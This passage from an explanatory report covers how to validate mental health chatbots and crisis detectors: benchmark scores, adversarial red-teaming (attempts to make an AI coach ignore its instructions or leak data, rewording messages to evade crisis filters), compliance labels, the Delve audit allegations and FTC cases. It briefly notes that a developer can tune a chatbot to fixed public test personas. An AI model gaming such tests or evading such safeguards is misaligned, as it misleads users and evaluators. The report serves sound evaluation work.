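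This is a sensible use of a benchmark, and publishing the lower first score was honest. But Mathew, the company's chief product officer, doesn't explain how VERA-MH's table of 20 numbers became a single score. A chatbot could lose 18 points through many small faults or a few dangerous ones, and a buyer would want to know which. The test designers' 2025 concept paper states that "it would be unwise to reduce safety to a single score".

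The six-point gain may also overstate the improvement. The personas are public and stay the same from one test to the next, so a developer can improve a chatbot's results on those 100 personas without improving it as much for other people. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and add that companies can select their best results unless someone independent checks the settings. A test with new personas would show how much of the gain carries over. Mathew reports that the assistant did better than general-purpose chatbots, but the assistant has a much narrower job and clinicians ready to take over, so the comparison is weak evidence of which underlying technology is safer.

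In March 2026, the nonprofit Partnership on AI held a workshop with AI companies, clinicians and people with experience of suicide and self-harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed it was not enough for AI companies to test their own systems against their own rubrics. Spring Health's score has the same weakness, although outsiders can inspect and run its test.

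A maker with a good VERA-MH result can fairly write, for example, "In 200 simulated English conversations, the automated judge found potentially harmful responses to suicide risk in 3." The maker should also publish all 20 numbers and name the test version and the models that played the users and judged the replies. If the maker changed the chatbot after an earlier run, they should report the earlier result too. A prototype team can do all of this for a few hundred dollars.

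The result doesn't support claims that a chatbot is "clinically proven", "safe for teenagers" or "safe for people in crisis". It also doesn't support claims about treatment, which need the trials described in the previous section. A score of 82 out of 100 doesn't mean that a chatbot is safe 82% of the time. Bentley and colleagues say that VERA-MH should not be "misused as a comprehensive certification".

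## What does adversarial validation require?

Adversarial validation requires testers who keep trying to make a tool fail, change tactics when an attempt doesn't work, and report how hard they tried. A good score on ordinary examples can't replace this testing, because it estimates the tool's average failure rate, and an attacker needs only one input that works. Crisis tools also need a different kind of test, because they must handle people who aren't attacking them, such as a teenager who hints at suicide and then denies it.

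### What 300 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a team picks 300 messages at random from those a service receives, runs them through a filter and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, so with a failure rate of 1%, the chance that all 300 pass is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

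The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three: after n random tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. That limit is about 10% after 30 clean tests and about 0.1% after 3,000. In their study of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues applied the rule to 318 conversations that their automated judge had flagged only weakly. None involved an at-risk user who got no crisis resources, so the upper limit was about 0.94%.

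The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample, but attackers choose their own. The same arithmetic favours attackers. If 1% of attempts get through, someone who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would probably do better, because they can build on near misses and reuse or share whatever works. A filter that fails on one ordinary message in 10,000 could still fail nearly every time against someone who has found the right wording.

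Adversarial testing can't prove that no wording will bypass a tool. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will trigger the behaviour. They still see value in testing before release, since it can close off many kinds of attack and make the rest too much trouble for most people. A builder can therefore report how much effort it took to defeat a tool, but can't honestly call it impossible to bypass.

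### What a credible report states

Two sets of official guidance help with what to write down. NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers red teaming, the security industry's term for this kind of testing. The other is *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Both are for developers of very powerful models that someone might misuse for purposes such as cyberattacks, so a student team needn't match the scale of testing, but the record-keeping takes little effort to copy.

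| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who the adversary is and what they know | A teenager with the app and an engineer with a copy of the model can try very different things |
| Whether testers could adapt | A fixed list of attacks shows only whether the tool stops those attacks |
| How much effort testers spent | No success in 20 minutes is much weaker evidence than no success in 200 hours |
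| Who the testers were | Builders know the weak points but may stop looking too soon, and outsiders may lack clinical knowledge |
| What counted as a failure | An "unsafe reply" could be lethal advice or a missing hotline number |
| How many harmless inputs the tool wrongly blocked | A filter that blocks everything resists every attack |

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only use the tool as any customer would. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the tool, including how its defences work. Grey-box attacks lie in between. The right assumption depends on the product. Anyone can download Mila's open-source guardrail and practise against it in private, so its testers should assume that attackers know everything about it. For an AI-text detector, the likely adversary is a student who can reword an essay and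 check it again. The NIST draft recommends giving testers at least as much information as an attacker would have, and stating anything the testers weren't told.

Adaptation matters because researchers have a history of publishing defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks, as Vassilev and colleagues note. They want the people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. NIST also wants testers who are independent of the developer and have no incentive to be lenient. A small team can do both by attacking its own tool during development and asking outsiders to attack it before release. The AI Security Institute accepts either outside testing or an outside assessment of the developer's own evidence. It also recommends regular reassessment as new attacks appear, so every report needs a date and a version number.

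Builders can easily underestimate how much effort attackers will put in. If one in 1,000 of an app's 100,000 users spends an hour trying to get round a filter, that adds up to 100 hours, more than most prototype teams could spend on testing. When testers have less time or expertise than real attackers, NIST's draft suggests making their task easier, for example by giving them extra access to the model.

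Validation should report wrongly blocked inputs alongside attack results, because filters that stop more attacks often block more harmless inputs too. Suppose a stricter filter stops 95 of 100 attacks instead of 80, but flags 10% of harmless conversations instead of 2%. A service with 10,000 harmless conversations a week would get 800 more false alarms each week. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring both at once, and point out that a new defence that does better on one measure and worse on the other can't simply be called an improvement.

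A hackathon team might report all this in a few sentences: "Two people who hadn't worked on the detector spent three hours each trying to express suicidal intent without setting off an alarm. They could see each result and change their wording. They succeeded in 14 of 60 attempts. The same version wrongly flagged 9 of 200 harmless messages." The 14 successes show that "robust" would be the wrong word for this detector, but 14 in 60 isn't the rate at which it would miss real crises, because the testers were trying to get past it.

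General guidance on evaluation won't necessarily prompt a team to do adversarial validation. For example, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left red-team testing out of its best-practice document on evaluations.

### What published stress tests leave out

Grow Therapy's paper on its AI coach describes broad adversarial testing. According to Scult and colleagues, engineers and clinicians tried to make the coach ignore its instructions, act as a therapist or reveal private data. An outside security organisation also tested it on topics such as self-harm and underage users, and the company checks whether the coach escalates harmless conversations. These are the right things to test, but the paper gives no results for any of them.

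The study of nine general-purpose models by Weilnhammer and colleagues shows how much more a report can include.

| What to state | Scult and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Several kinds of attack, but not what the testers knew | A simulated user with one of 30 profiles, under instructions to provoke a failure |
| Adaptation | Not stated | Yes, after every reply |
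| Effort | Not stated | Up to ten turns, with three conversations per profile for each model |
| Testers | Company staff and an unnamed outside organisation | A named language model |
| Failure | General aims, with no pass mark | Scores from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental health risk, with some checks by clinicians |
| Harmless inputs | Tested, but no error rate | Simulated healthy users, who received less concerning replies |

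Even the fuller report only partly covers the last item, because a low concern score for healthy users doesn't show how often a chatbot gave them a crisis message they didn't need.

Companies have good reason to keep some details private, since a published attack can help the next attacker. But no one could learn how to defeat the coach from the number of hours, attempts and successes. Leaving those numbers out isn't deceptive in a paper about organising oversight, but without them a clinic can't treat the outside audit as evidence that the coach is hard to manipulate. The paper's description would fit an audit that found 40 serious problems as well as one that found none.

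Adversarial validation requires up-to-date attacks as well as a published score. Stamatis and colleagues ran a published set of multi-turn attacks on Ash and six general-purpose models, and all seven scored close to 100%. The test had become too easy to show differences between them. Adding a single phrase weakened Ash's performance on another of the team's tests, so a near-perfect score against one set of attacks is a poor guide to how a chatbot handles others.

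A test can be called "red teaming" even if nobody was trying to cause a failure. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for 369 simulated therapy sessions between six AI systems and 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems. The patients were meant to behave realistically rather than to defeat the chatbot. The study does define a good crisis response in advance, as one in which the chatbot assesses the danger, calms the situation, recommends emergency services and asks for a human to be consulted.

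Steenstra and colleagues also object that human testers can't reveal the worst harms of therapy, because testers are playing patients and won't get worse after a bad session. They try to address this by tracking each simulated patient's hopelessness and other feelings during the session. Reviewers can use this to find worrying exchanges, but a simulated patient can't be harmed either, and its hopelessness is a language model's estimate rather than an observation of a person.

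### When the person evading the tool is in distress

Most people whom a crisis detector misses are probably not attacking it. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) points out that real psychiatric patients often withhold their history, play down symptoms and resist advice, while most simulated patients answer whatever they are asked. Some people also hide danger on purpose. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research that adolescents often fear a provider will tell their parents if they disclose something.

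For malicious attackers, the useful measure is how much effort they need to get past a filter. Distressed users don't usually make 300 attempts to find a gap, so the useful measure for them is how often the tool misses them. Random sampling is appropriate again for measuring this, provided the sample contains enough people who hint, deny or take back what they said. If a tool completes 300 tests without a failure but only 30 of them use indirect messages, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate for indirect messages, not 1%.

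SAFE-Teen has a good design for this problem. It turns 106 scenarios written by clinicians into 983 versions that differ in how a simulated teenager behaves. When a chatbot asks about danger, for example, the teenager may answer plainly, share only part of the story, hint at it or deny it. The conversation up to that point is the same in each version, so a difference in the chatbot's later replies probably comes from the teenager's answer. SAFE-Teen ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. About half of the conversations included an added instruction that the user was aged 13 to 17 and that safety came first.

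| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence or failing to address it | 54% | 15% |
| Failing to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instruction specifically told chatbots to avoid emotional dependence, and failures of that kind became much less common. It did not improve how they handled indirect suicide risk, perhaps because a chatbot has to recognise a hint before it can follow an instruction about danger.

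Without the instruction, failures on emotional dependence were also 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager turned down outside help than when they accepted it. With the instruction, the difference was only 1.6 points. When the teenager challenged a limit the chatbot had set, inappropriate mental health diagnoses rose by 11.8 points without the instruction and 9.9 with it. For the five types of failure the team compared, these reactions mattered more than how much the teenager disclosed. A test set of only vague messages would therefore miss some of these failures.

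Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning text that nine of the chatbots produced before replying. In 6% of cases, the text mentioned a risk but the chatbot skipped or delayed a step the scoring rules required, almost always because the teenager had already refused it. An automated judge failed 68% of those replies. The teenager's refusals had much the same effect as an attack, even though they weren't meant to trick the chatbot.

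Backing off isn't always wrong, since a real teenager who hears the same advice three times may close the app. SAFE-Teen can't show which response would keep that teenager safer, because no adolescents took part. It also tested general-purpose models without the extra safeguards of a finished product, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often a crisis detector fails. The judge's agreement with clinicians when rating replies was moderate, with an alpha of 0.66 on 58 ratings.

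The overall failure rates, 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it, are partly worst-case figures because the team counted a chatbot as failing a safety rule in a scenario if it broke the rule in any version of that scenario. The matched comparisons without the instruction counted each version separately, and the failure rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when they declined it. These rates are lower, as expected with separate counting, but they cover a different set of conversations.

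Builders of crisis detectors can copy the matched design on a small scale by writing direct, hinted and retracted versions of each case and publishing recall for each version. If a detector caught 95 of 100 direct messages, 70 of 100 hints and 60 of 100 retracted statements, its overall recall of 75% would not show its most important weakness, which is that it misses far more hints and retracted statements than direct messages.

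The test also needs retractions from people who were not at risk, because many people who write "I was joking" were joking. Without them, a detector that kept every alarm on after a retraction would get a perfect score, and a helpline would discover the false alarms only after installing it. Wysa's crisis pathway had the opposite fault, because users could close it too easily.

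## What do compliance badges and regulatory labels prove?

Most compliance badges and regulatory labels concern how a company handles data or its product's regulatory status. They provide little or no evidence that a tool detects a crisis or helps a patient. FDA clearance and the European CE mark provide the most, because both can involve a review of clinical evidence, but that evidence may be thin and applies only to a particular product and use.

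| Label | Who grants it | What they examine | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HIPAA compliant" | Nobody official | Nothing, unless the seller or a consultant reviews its handling of health data | Whether the tool works |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | Controls over security, and over other matters the company chooses to include | Whether the tool works |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | How the company manages risks to its information | Whether the tool works |
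| FDA registration | Nobody; the company registers itself and pays a fee | Nothing about the product's performance | Whether the tool is safe or works |
| FDA Breakthrough Device designation | The FDA | Whether the product could plausibly improve treatment or diagnosis of a serious condition | Whether it does |
| FDA clearance | The FDA | Whether the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | Often, how patients fare with it |
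| CE mark on a medical device | The manufacturer, with an outside reviewer for all but the lowest-risk devices | Whether the product meets EU safety and performance rules | How strong the clinical evidence is |

### HIPAA, SOC 2 and ISO 27001

The US Department of Health and Human Services enforces HIPAA but doesn't certify anyone as compliant. Consultants can review a company and issue a certificate, but the certificate has no official standing. The law covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It often doesn't cover a self-help app that people download themselves, so "HIPAA compliant" may be only a voluntary promise. For a hackathon detector that has processed only synthetic data, the phrase describes little more than an intention to comply.

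A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, such as who can open the customer database. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers how they worked over several months. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants can examine security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. They never use the word "compliance" in these examinations, although sellers often write "SOC 2 compliant". Professional rules restrict the full report to readers who know enough about the system, so the public usually sees only a logo.

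For a crisis detector, "processing integrity" would normally mean something narrower than accuracy. An accountant might confirm that every message reached the detector and that every alarm reached a counsellor, but that wouldn't show whether the detector recognised the right messages.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits the company and issues a certificate that states its scope. A buyer should read the scope, because a certificate for a company's head office may not cover the servers that store its chatbot's conversations.

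### What an honest audit is worth

People tell mental health chatbots things they may have told nobody else. In 2020, a blackmailer with stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy centres, emailed patients and threatened to publish their therapy notes. A chatbot that gave excellent advice could still expose its users to the same harm if the company behind it stored their conversations carelessly. An honest audit is good evidence about that risk, and a buyer can reasonably insist on one before sending the company any patient data.

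An audit can also bear indirectly on clinical safety. A detector that goes offline for a night misses every crisis that night, and the availability part of a SOC 2 examination covers the controls meant to prevent such outages. Accountants also look at how a company approves software changes. Good records of those changes help a buyer check whether the version on sale is the one researchers tested.

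A company could describe such an audit fairly in two sentences: "An independent accounting firm examined our security controls from January to June, and customers can request the report. The examination did not cover the accuracy of our crisis detector."

### The accusations against Delve

All of this assumes that the audit actually took place. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a US startup, of faking security audits on a large scale. Delve sold software for getting through these audits and promised to cut months of work to days. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the company was valued at $300 million and that its clients included firms handling Americans' health data.

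DeepDelver (2026), who wrote the post *Delve*, worked for one of Delve's clients and had compared notes with people at others. The post alleges that Delve gave clients invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and relied on audit firms that signed without checking. DeepDelver, who used the software, says it came with ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, three made-up security incidents and ten default risks. According to the post, a client could accept each of these with a click, and could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any of the work. DeepDelver says that page advertised a penetration test (a simulated attack on the client's systems) that nobody had carried out.

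DeepDelver also says that Delve first asked for $15,000 and ended at $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, that would have been only $30 an hour for skilled security testers. A price this low doesn't prove fraud, since a startup may sell at a loss to win customers, but it should have made a buyer ask who would do the testing.

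WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software, relays DeepDelver's figures on leaked drafts of 494 SOC 2 reports in its blog post *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Apart from the client's name and logo, 493 of the drafts were nearly identical. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusion and the same typing error in a sentence stating that the client had reported no security incidents.

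Some repetition is normal, because accountants use standard wording and small companies have similar systems. The missing incidents are harder to explain. If each client had a 2% chance of recording an incident during the period, the chance that all 259 recorded none would be about 0.5%. Startups may be bad at recording incidents, but an auditor should notice that too. The drafts would be weaker evidence against the final reports if auditors had rewritten them substantially before signing, but DeepDelver alleges that they did not.

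DeepDelver admits that the client knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. This admission makes the account somewhat more believable. It also shows why such a system could last, since a client that needs a badge to close a sale has little reason to complain that the badge was too easy to get.

### What Delve denies, and what both sides accept

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, first called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to a timeline from Infinity Compliance. The company also said it had never signed an audit report, and compared itself to tax preparation software. In a fuller statement in April, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for falling short of the company's standard. He also accused the anonymous writer of buying the product under false pretences, stealing internal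 data and using it for a smear campaign.

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's position | What both accounts support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board minutes, risk assessments and policies | Delve supplied fake evidence | These were templates, meant only as starting points | Delve gave clients pre-written documents |
| Auditors | They approved conclusions that Delve had written | Independent auditors issue the reports, and Delve never signs them | Delve connected clients with audit firms, and later said it was removing some of them |
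| The leaked data | Delve had left a spreadsheet open to the public | An attacker stole it | An internal spreadsheet about audits got out |

Delve has a fair point about templates. Many companies start from a standard password policy, which is harmless if they follow it. But minutes record an event, so a template for them is only useful if a meeting takes place and someone fills in what happened. Kaushik's April statement does not address the most serious allegation, that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance. An auditor is not an independent check if the conclusion comes from the company selling the audit.

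Delve also told customers that it would pay for new audits and penetration tests, and that it had stopped any automation that interacts with auditors' work. A company might do this because its old audits were bad, or because re-auditing was the quickest way to calm frightened customers. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". The removal shows that an investor wanted to distance itself from Delve, but it doesn't settle whether the reports were false.

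Two security incidents at Delve's customers are also weaker evidence against Delve than they may seem, because companies with thorough, honest audits get hacked too. On March 27, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software package. These versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. ComplianceHub reports that a class action in Texas alleges LiteLLM's maker got its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 documents through Delve. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had also handled the certifications of Context AI, whose own incident led to a breach at the web hosting company Vercel. To connect either breach to Delve, someone would have to show that a proper audit would have found the weakness the attackers used.

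The Texas complaint alleges that at least 494 reports were fabricated. That number matches the one in the leak, so the complaint probably repeats the same evidence and shouldn't count as a second source. ComplianceHub noted in April that the claims were unproven and that no court had found any defendant liable. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still described the claims as allegations.

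### Why reading one report isn't enough

Accountants were worried about fast, cheap audits before anyone accused Delve. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit company Schellman, who said that any five reports from some firms, which he didn't name, would be "all exactly the same".

A single buyer is very unlikely to notice this kind of failure. A hospital that asks a chatbot company for its SOC 2 report sees one document with the right company's name on it. Someone would have to compare several reports to spot the copied text, and few people outside the audit firm can do that because the reports are confidential.

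The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 work, has started to use this kind of comparison in its peer review programme, where accounting firms review one another's work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert warning that checking one client's file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look too short, reviewers may now compare about five of its examinations, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A firm that doesn't tailor its examinations to each client has broken professional standards, even if every client's security is good.

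The Journal of Accountancy recommends that buyers ask about the accounting firm's size, qualifications and peer review results, and whether the tests in the report fit the system it describes. A buyer of a therapy chatbot might check whether the report mentions stored conversations. A report so generic that it could also describe a payroll company should prompt more questions.

### What Wysa's Breakthrough designation means

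Sellers of health products often mention the FDA, and "FDA registered" is the weakest such claim. Companies that make medical devices for the US market generally have to register with the agency and list their products. The FDA doesn't assess a product's performance when it accepts a registration, and under its rules it is misleading to suggest that registration means official approval.

The FDA decides whether to grant a Breakthrough Device designation, but it does so before the company applies for authorisation to sell the product. The product must be one that could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively, and it must meet at least one further criterion, such as having no approved alternative. The company has to show a reasonable expectation of benefit, which preliminary data can support. Designation gives the company more advice from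 FDA staff and priority when it applies for authorisation. By 2025 the agency had designated more than 1,000 devices and authorised fewer than one in five of them for sale.

Wysa announced its designation in 2022 for the use of its chatbot by adults who have chronic musculoskeletal pain together with depression and anxiety. The designation suggests that FDA staff found the early evidence promising for those patients. It doesn't permit Wysa to sell the chatbot as a treatment, and it doesn't apply to other users, such as teenagers with eating disorders, whose warning signs the consumer app missed in Common Sense Media's tests.

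A seller could accurately write, "The FDA has given our product Breakthrough Device designation for adults with chronic pain, depression and anxiety, but has not yet decided whether the product is safe and effective." Many sellers would shorten this to "FDA Breakthrough Device", and a parent choosing an app would probably take that to mean the FDA had judged the product's quality.

### Clearance with little clinical data

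Clearance is a much stronger label because the FDA reviews the product before it goes on sale. In the usual route, 510(k), the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This often requires no new study of patients. For example, an AI tool that measures the heart on a scan may only need to match an older tool's measurements on stored images.

Clearance can also rest on evidence directly relevant to mental health. In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, an app for adults with major depression who also take antidepressants, after a trial that randomly assigned 386 people to the app or a sham version. A buyer therefore has to look up what the company submitted.

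Three studies of FDA-authorised AI devices show how much the evidence varies. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 authorisations in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). They found no published clinical validation data for 226 of the devices (43%), and a randomised trial for only 22.

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there was none for 218 (24%), and were unclear for the remaining 180. Of the 505 devices with a study, only 145 had results broken down by sex and 117 by age group. Without results by age group, a buyer usually couldn't tell from the summary whether a device worked as well for teenagers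 as for adults.

These figures describe the public record, and the FDA may have seen confidential data that the researchers couldn't. Most of the devices analyse medical images, and a test on stored scans can be reasonable evidence for that use. A therapy chatbot changes what its user does next, so stored conversations can't show how it would perform. Readers can take the percentages as a warning that "FDA cleared" doesn't guarantee a patient study, but the same rates may not hold for mental health tools.

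In the third study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined whether devices without clinical validation are later recalled. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

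Earlier testing with patients could plausibly have caught some of these errors, but the study can't establish that. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, and the companies may have been more likely to skip clinical studies. Either could produce a link between recalls and missing validation. A device with no recalls may simply have few users.

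Manufacturers apply the CE mark themselves to show that a product meets EU rules. The mark also appears on toys and phone chargers, so it doesn't by itself identify a medical device. For medical devices above the lowest risk class, a private organisation called a notified body must first review the manufacturer's evidence, and the body's four-digit number appears beside the mark. EU rules require a clinical evaluation of every medical device, but a manufacturer can sometimes rely on published studies of an equivalent product. A buyer considering a chatbot should check which intended use the mark covers and ask to see the clinical evaluation.

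### What changed in January 2026

Some medical software needs no clearance. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, software that helps a health professional make a decision can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions. A program that read a patient's records and recommended a single next step to a psychiatrist could therefore reach clinics without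 FDA review.

The reason for the change is sensible, since the old approach gave developers an incentive to pad a good recommendation with worse alternatives just to stay exempt. But the new approach relies more on clinicians to catch mistakes, and a busy clinician may find it easier to accept one suggestion than to choose among three.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives treatment advice directly to patients. A crisis detector that interrupts a conversation on its own wouldn't qualify either. An urgent suicide alert would be a poor fit even if it went to a clinician, who might not have time to review the reasons behind it. If a tool does qualify, its seller can truthfully say it "meets FDA guidance" even though no one at the agency has looked at it. A clinic that buys one has to ask the seller for test results, because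 there will be no FDA summary.

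## What does the law do about unsupported safety claims?

US law requires sellers to have evidence for a safety claim before they make it. But nobody checks that evidence before most products go on sale, and regulators have brought few cases about how well an AI tool works. Those cases have usually ended with a promise or an order to stop making the claim. State laws on AI therapy mostly ban certain claims outright, even if the seller could prove them.

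### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires sellers to have evidence for their claims, which it calls "substantiation". In its policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasons that buyers assume a company has a reasonable basis for its claims and would trust the claims less if they knew it had none. An unsupported claim therefore breaks the law even if it later proves true. If a company advertises in March that its detector "catches 90% of crisis messages" but first tests it in June, it breaks the law in March, whatever the June result. The FTC may still consider that result when it decides whether to bring a case.

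The amount of evidence a seller needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim could do, the value of a true one, the cost of testing, and what experts consider reasonable. Sellers who mention a particular kind of support must have it, so a seller who says "tests prove" a claim must have tests that do so.

The FTC considers the cost of testing, which gives small builders a little leeway. But FTC staff warn in the *Health Products Compliance Guidance* that a company can't make whatever claim it likes just because research is expensive. A team that can't afford a trial can still advertise exactly what its bench test found.

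If reasonable customers could understand an ad in two ways, the seller needs evidence for both meanings. A company that sold the hackathon team's detector as "clinically designed" might therefore have to show that clinicians had checked its decisions, even if the company meant only that the detector errs towards false alarms.

### What counts as evidence for a health claim

Health and safety claims need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means tests or studies that experts in the condition have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of all other relevant research. For a health benefit, FTC staff generally expect a randomised controlled trial in people, with a result large enough to matter to patients.

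The guidance covers health apps as well as pills, and several of its examples resemble claims about mental health chatbots.

| What the seller offers | How FTC staff treat it |
|---|---|
| A survey in which 75% of customers noticed an improvement | Never enough to show that the product caused it |
| A trial in which users improved, but no more than the control group | Doesn't support the claim |
| A depression trial with one significant result among eight measures | Could be chance |
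| A medical institution's advice to do the kind of activity the product offers | Doesn't replace a study of the product |
| A study of people unlike the intended customers | Counts only if experts would accept applying it to those customers |
| A treatment claim with "for entertainment purposes only" below it | The disclaimer contradicts the claim and doesn't cure it |

The third row describes a trial of a brain stimulation device. If a treatment did nothing and the eight measures were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference would be about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). The fourth row resembles the case of a chatbot seller who relies on CBT's general reputation.

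The guidance doesn't have the force of law, and its preference for randomised trials is disputed. NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023) reports that the FTC later said not every health claim needs a randomised trial. *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*, by the law firm Keller and Heckman, cites a case that the drug company Bayer won after the FTC's expert had insisted on a trial of the full product. The court found that this demand conflicted with the long-standing meaning of the standard.

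A trial would also be the wrong way to test some claims, such as a detector's accuracy. That accuracy depends on whether the detector's results agree with a reliable diagnosis, and the FTC's objections to one health app were mostly about this agreement.

### Four claims that regulators challenged

The sellers of these four products made the same kinds of claims as makers of crisis detectors and guardrails, though none of the products was a mental health chatbot.

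| Product | Claim | What the evidence showed | How the mismatch came to light | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmara, an app that checks images for sexually transmitted infections (STIs) | Up to 94.4% accurate for ten or more conditions | The main study covered four infections | FTC staff compared the advertising with the study | The maker withdrew the app, refunded some customers and promised to delete their data |
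| Workado's AI-text detector | 98% accurate | About 53% on non-academic text | Independent testing, which the FTC cited in its complaint | An order to stop claims without evidence and notify customers |
| Evolv's AI weapons scanner | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | It missed weapons and flagged laptops | Incidents in schools, a leaked test report and an FTC investigation | An order against unsupported claims, and a right for some schools to cancel |
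| Pieces Technologies' software for summarising hospital records | Fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | Texas called the figure "likely inaccurate" but gave no figure of its own | An investigation by the state attorney general | Five years of explaining any advertised metric, or an independent audit |

### Right number, wrong task

Calmara's makers advertised it in 2024 as a way to check a sexual partner's STI status "on the spot". In a letter to the company, the FTC (2024) listed problems that the company had largely acknowledged in its own study. Some of the images used to train and test the AI came from people who had never had a diagnostic test, so nobody could be sure whether the AI's answers were right. The AI was tested on a small number of images, and four of the study's five authors worked for the company or were its paid consultants.

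Staff were also concerned that the AI looked for visible symptoms, which many infected people don't have. Suppose 100 partners are infected and half have visible signs. If the app detected 94% of the visible infections and none of the others, it would find 47. The other 53 people might get a reassuring result, which could be worse than no result if a couple then stopped using condoms.

The FTC demanded the company's evidence in June 2024, three months after launch, and closed the investigation in July without an order. Its reasons included the small number of US users and sales and the company's promises. The founders also promised not to misrepresent the accuracy of any similar product in future. The agency said that closing the case was not a decision on whether anyone had broken the law.

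Workado made a similar error. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed 98% accuracy in detecting all types of AI-written text, but its model was trained to classify only academic writing. Customers mostly submitted marketing text.

The FTC describes the 53% figure in two ways, and neither supports Workado's 98% claim. In the analysis, it is the share of non-academic, AI-written text that the model classified correctly. That would make it a recall figure, which doesn't show how often the detector flagged human writing. In its announcement, the FTC presents 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content and compares the product to a coin toss. The comparison is fair only if the detector also flagged about half of human-written texts. A detector that flagged 53% of AI texts and 1% of human ones would miss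 many AI texts but rarely lead to a false accusation against a student.

The order became final in August 2025. The FTC requires Workado to keep its evidence, email eligible customers and file compliance reports. The published terms also required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. That description would let buyers see what kind of text a test had used, which Workado left out of its original claim. The listed terms include no fine or refunds.

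### A leaked report and an untestable error rate

Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 US schools. The company had advertised that they would find every weapon and ignore harmless items, with 70% lower labour costs than metal detectors. The FTC alleged that the scanners had failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student in October 2022. School officials raised the sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. If that means half of the students without weapons set off an alarm, staff at a school with 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 of them every morning. Crisis detectors have the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

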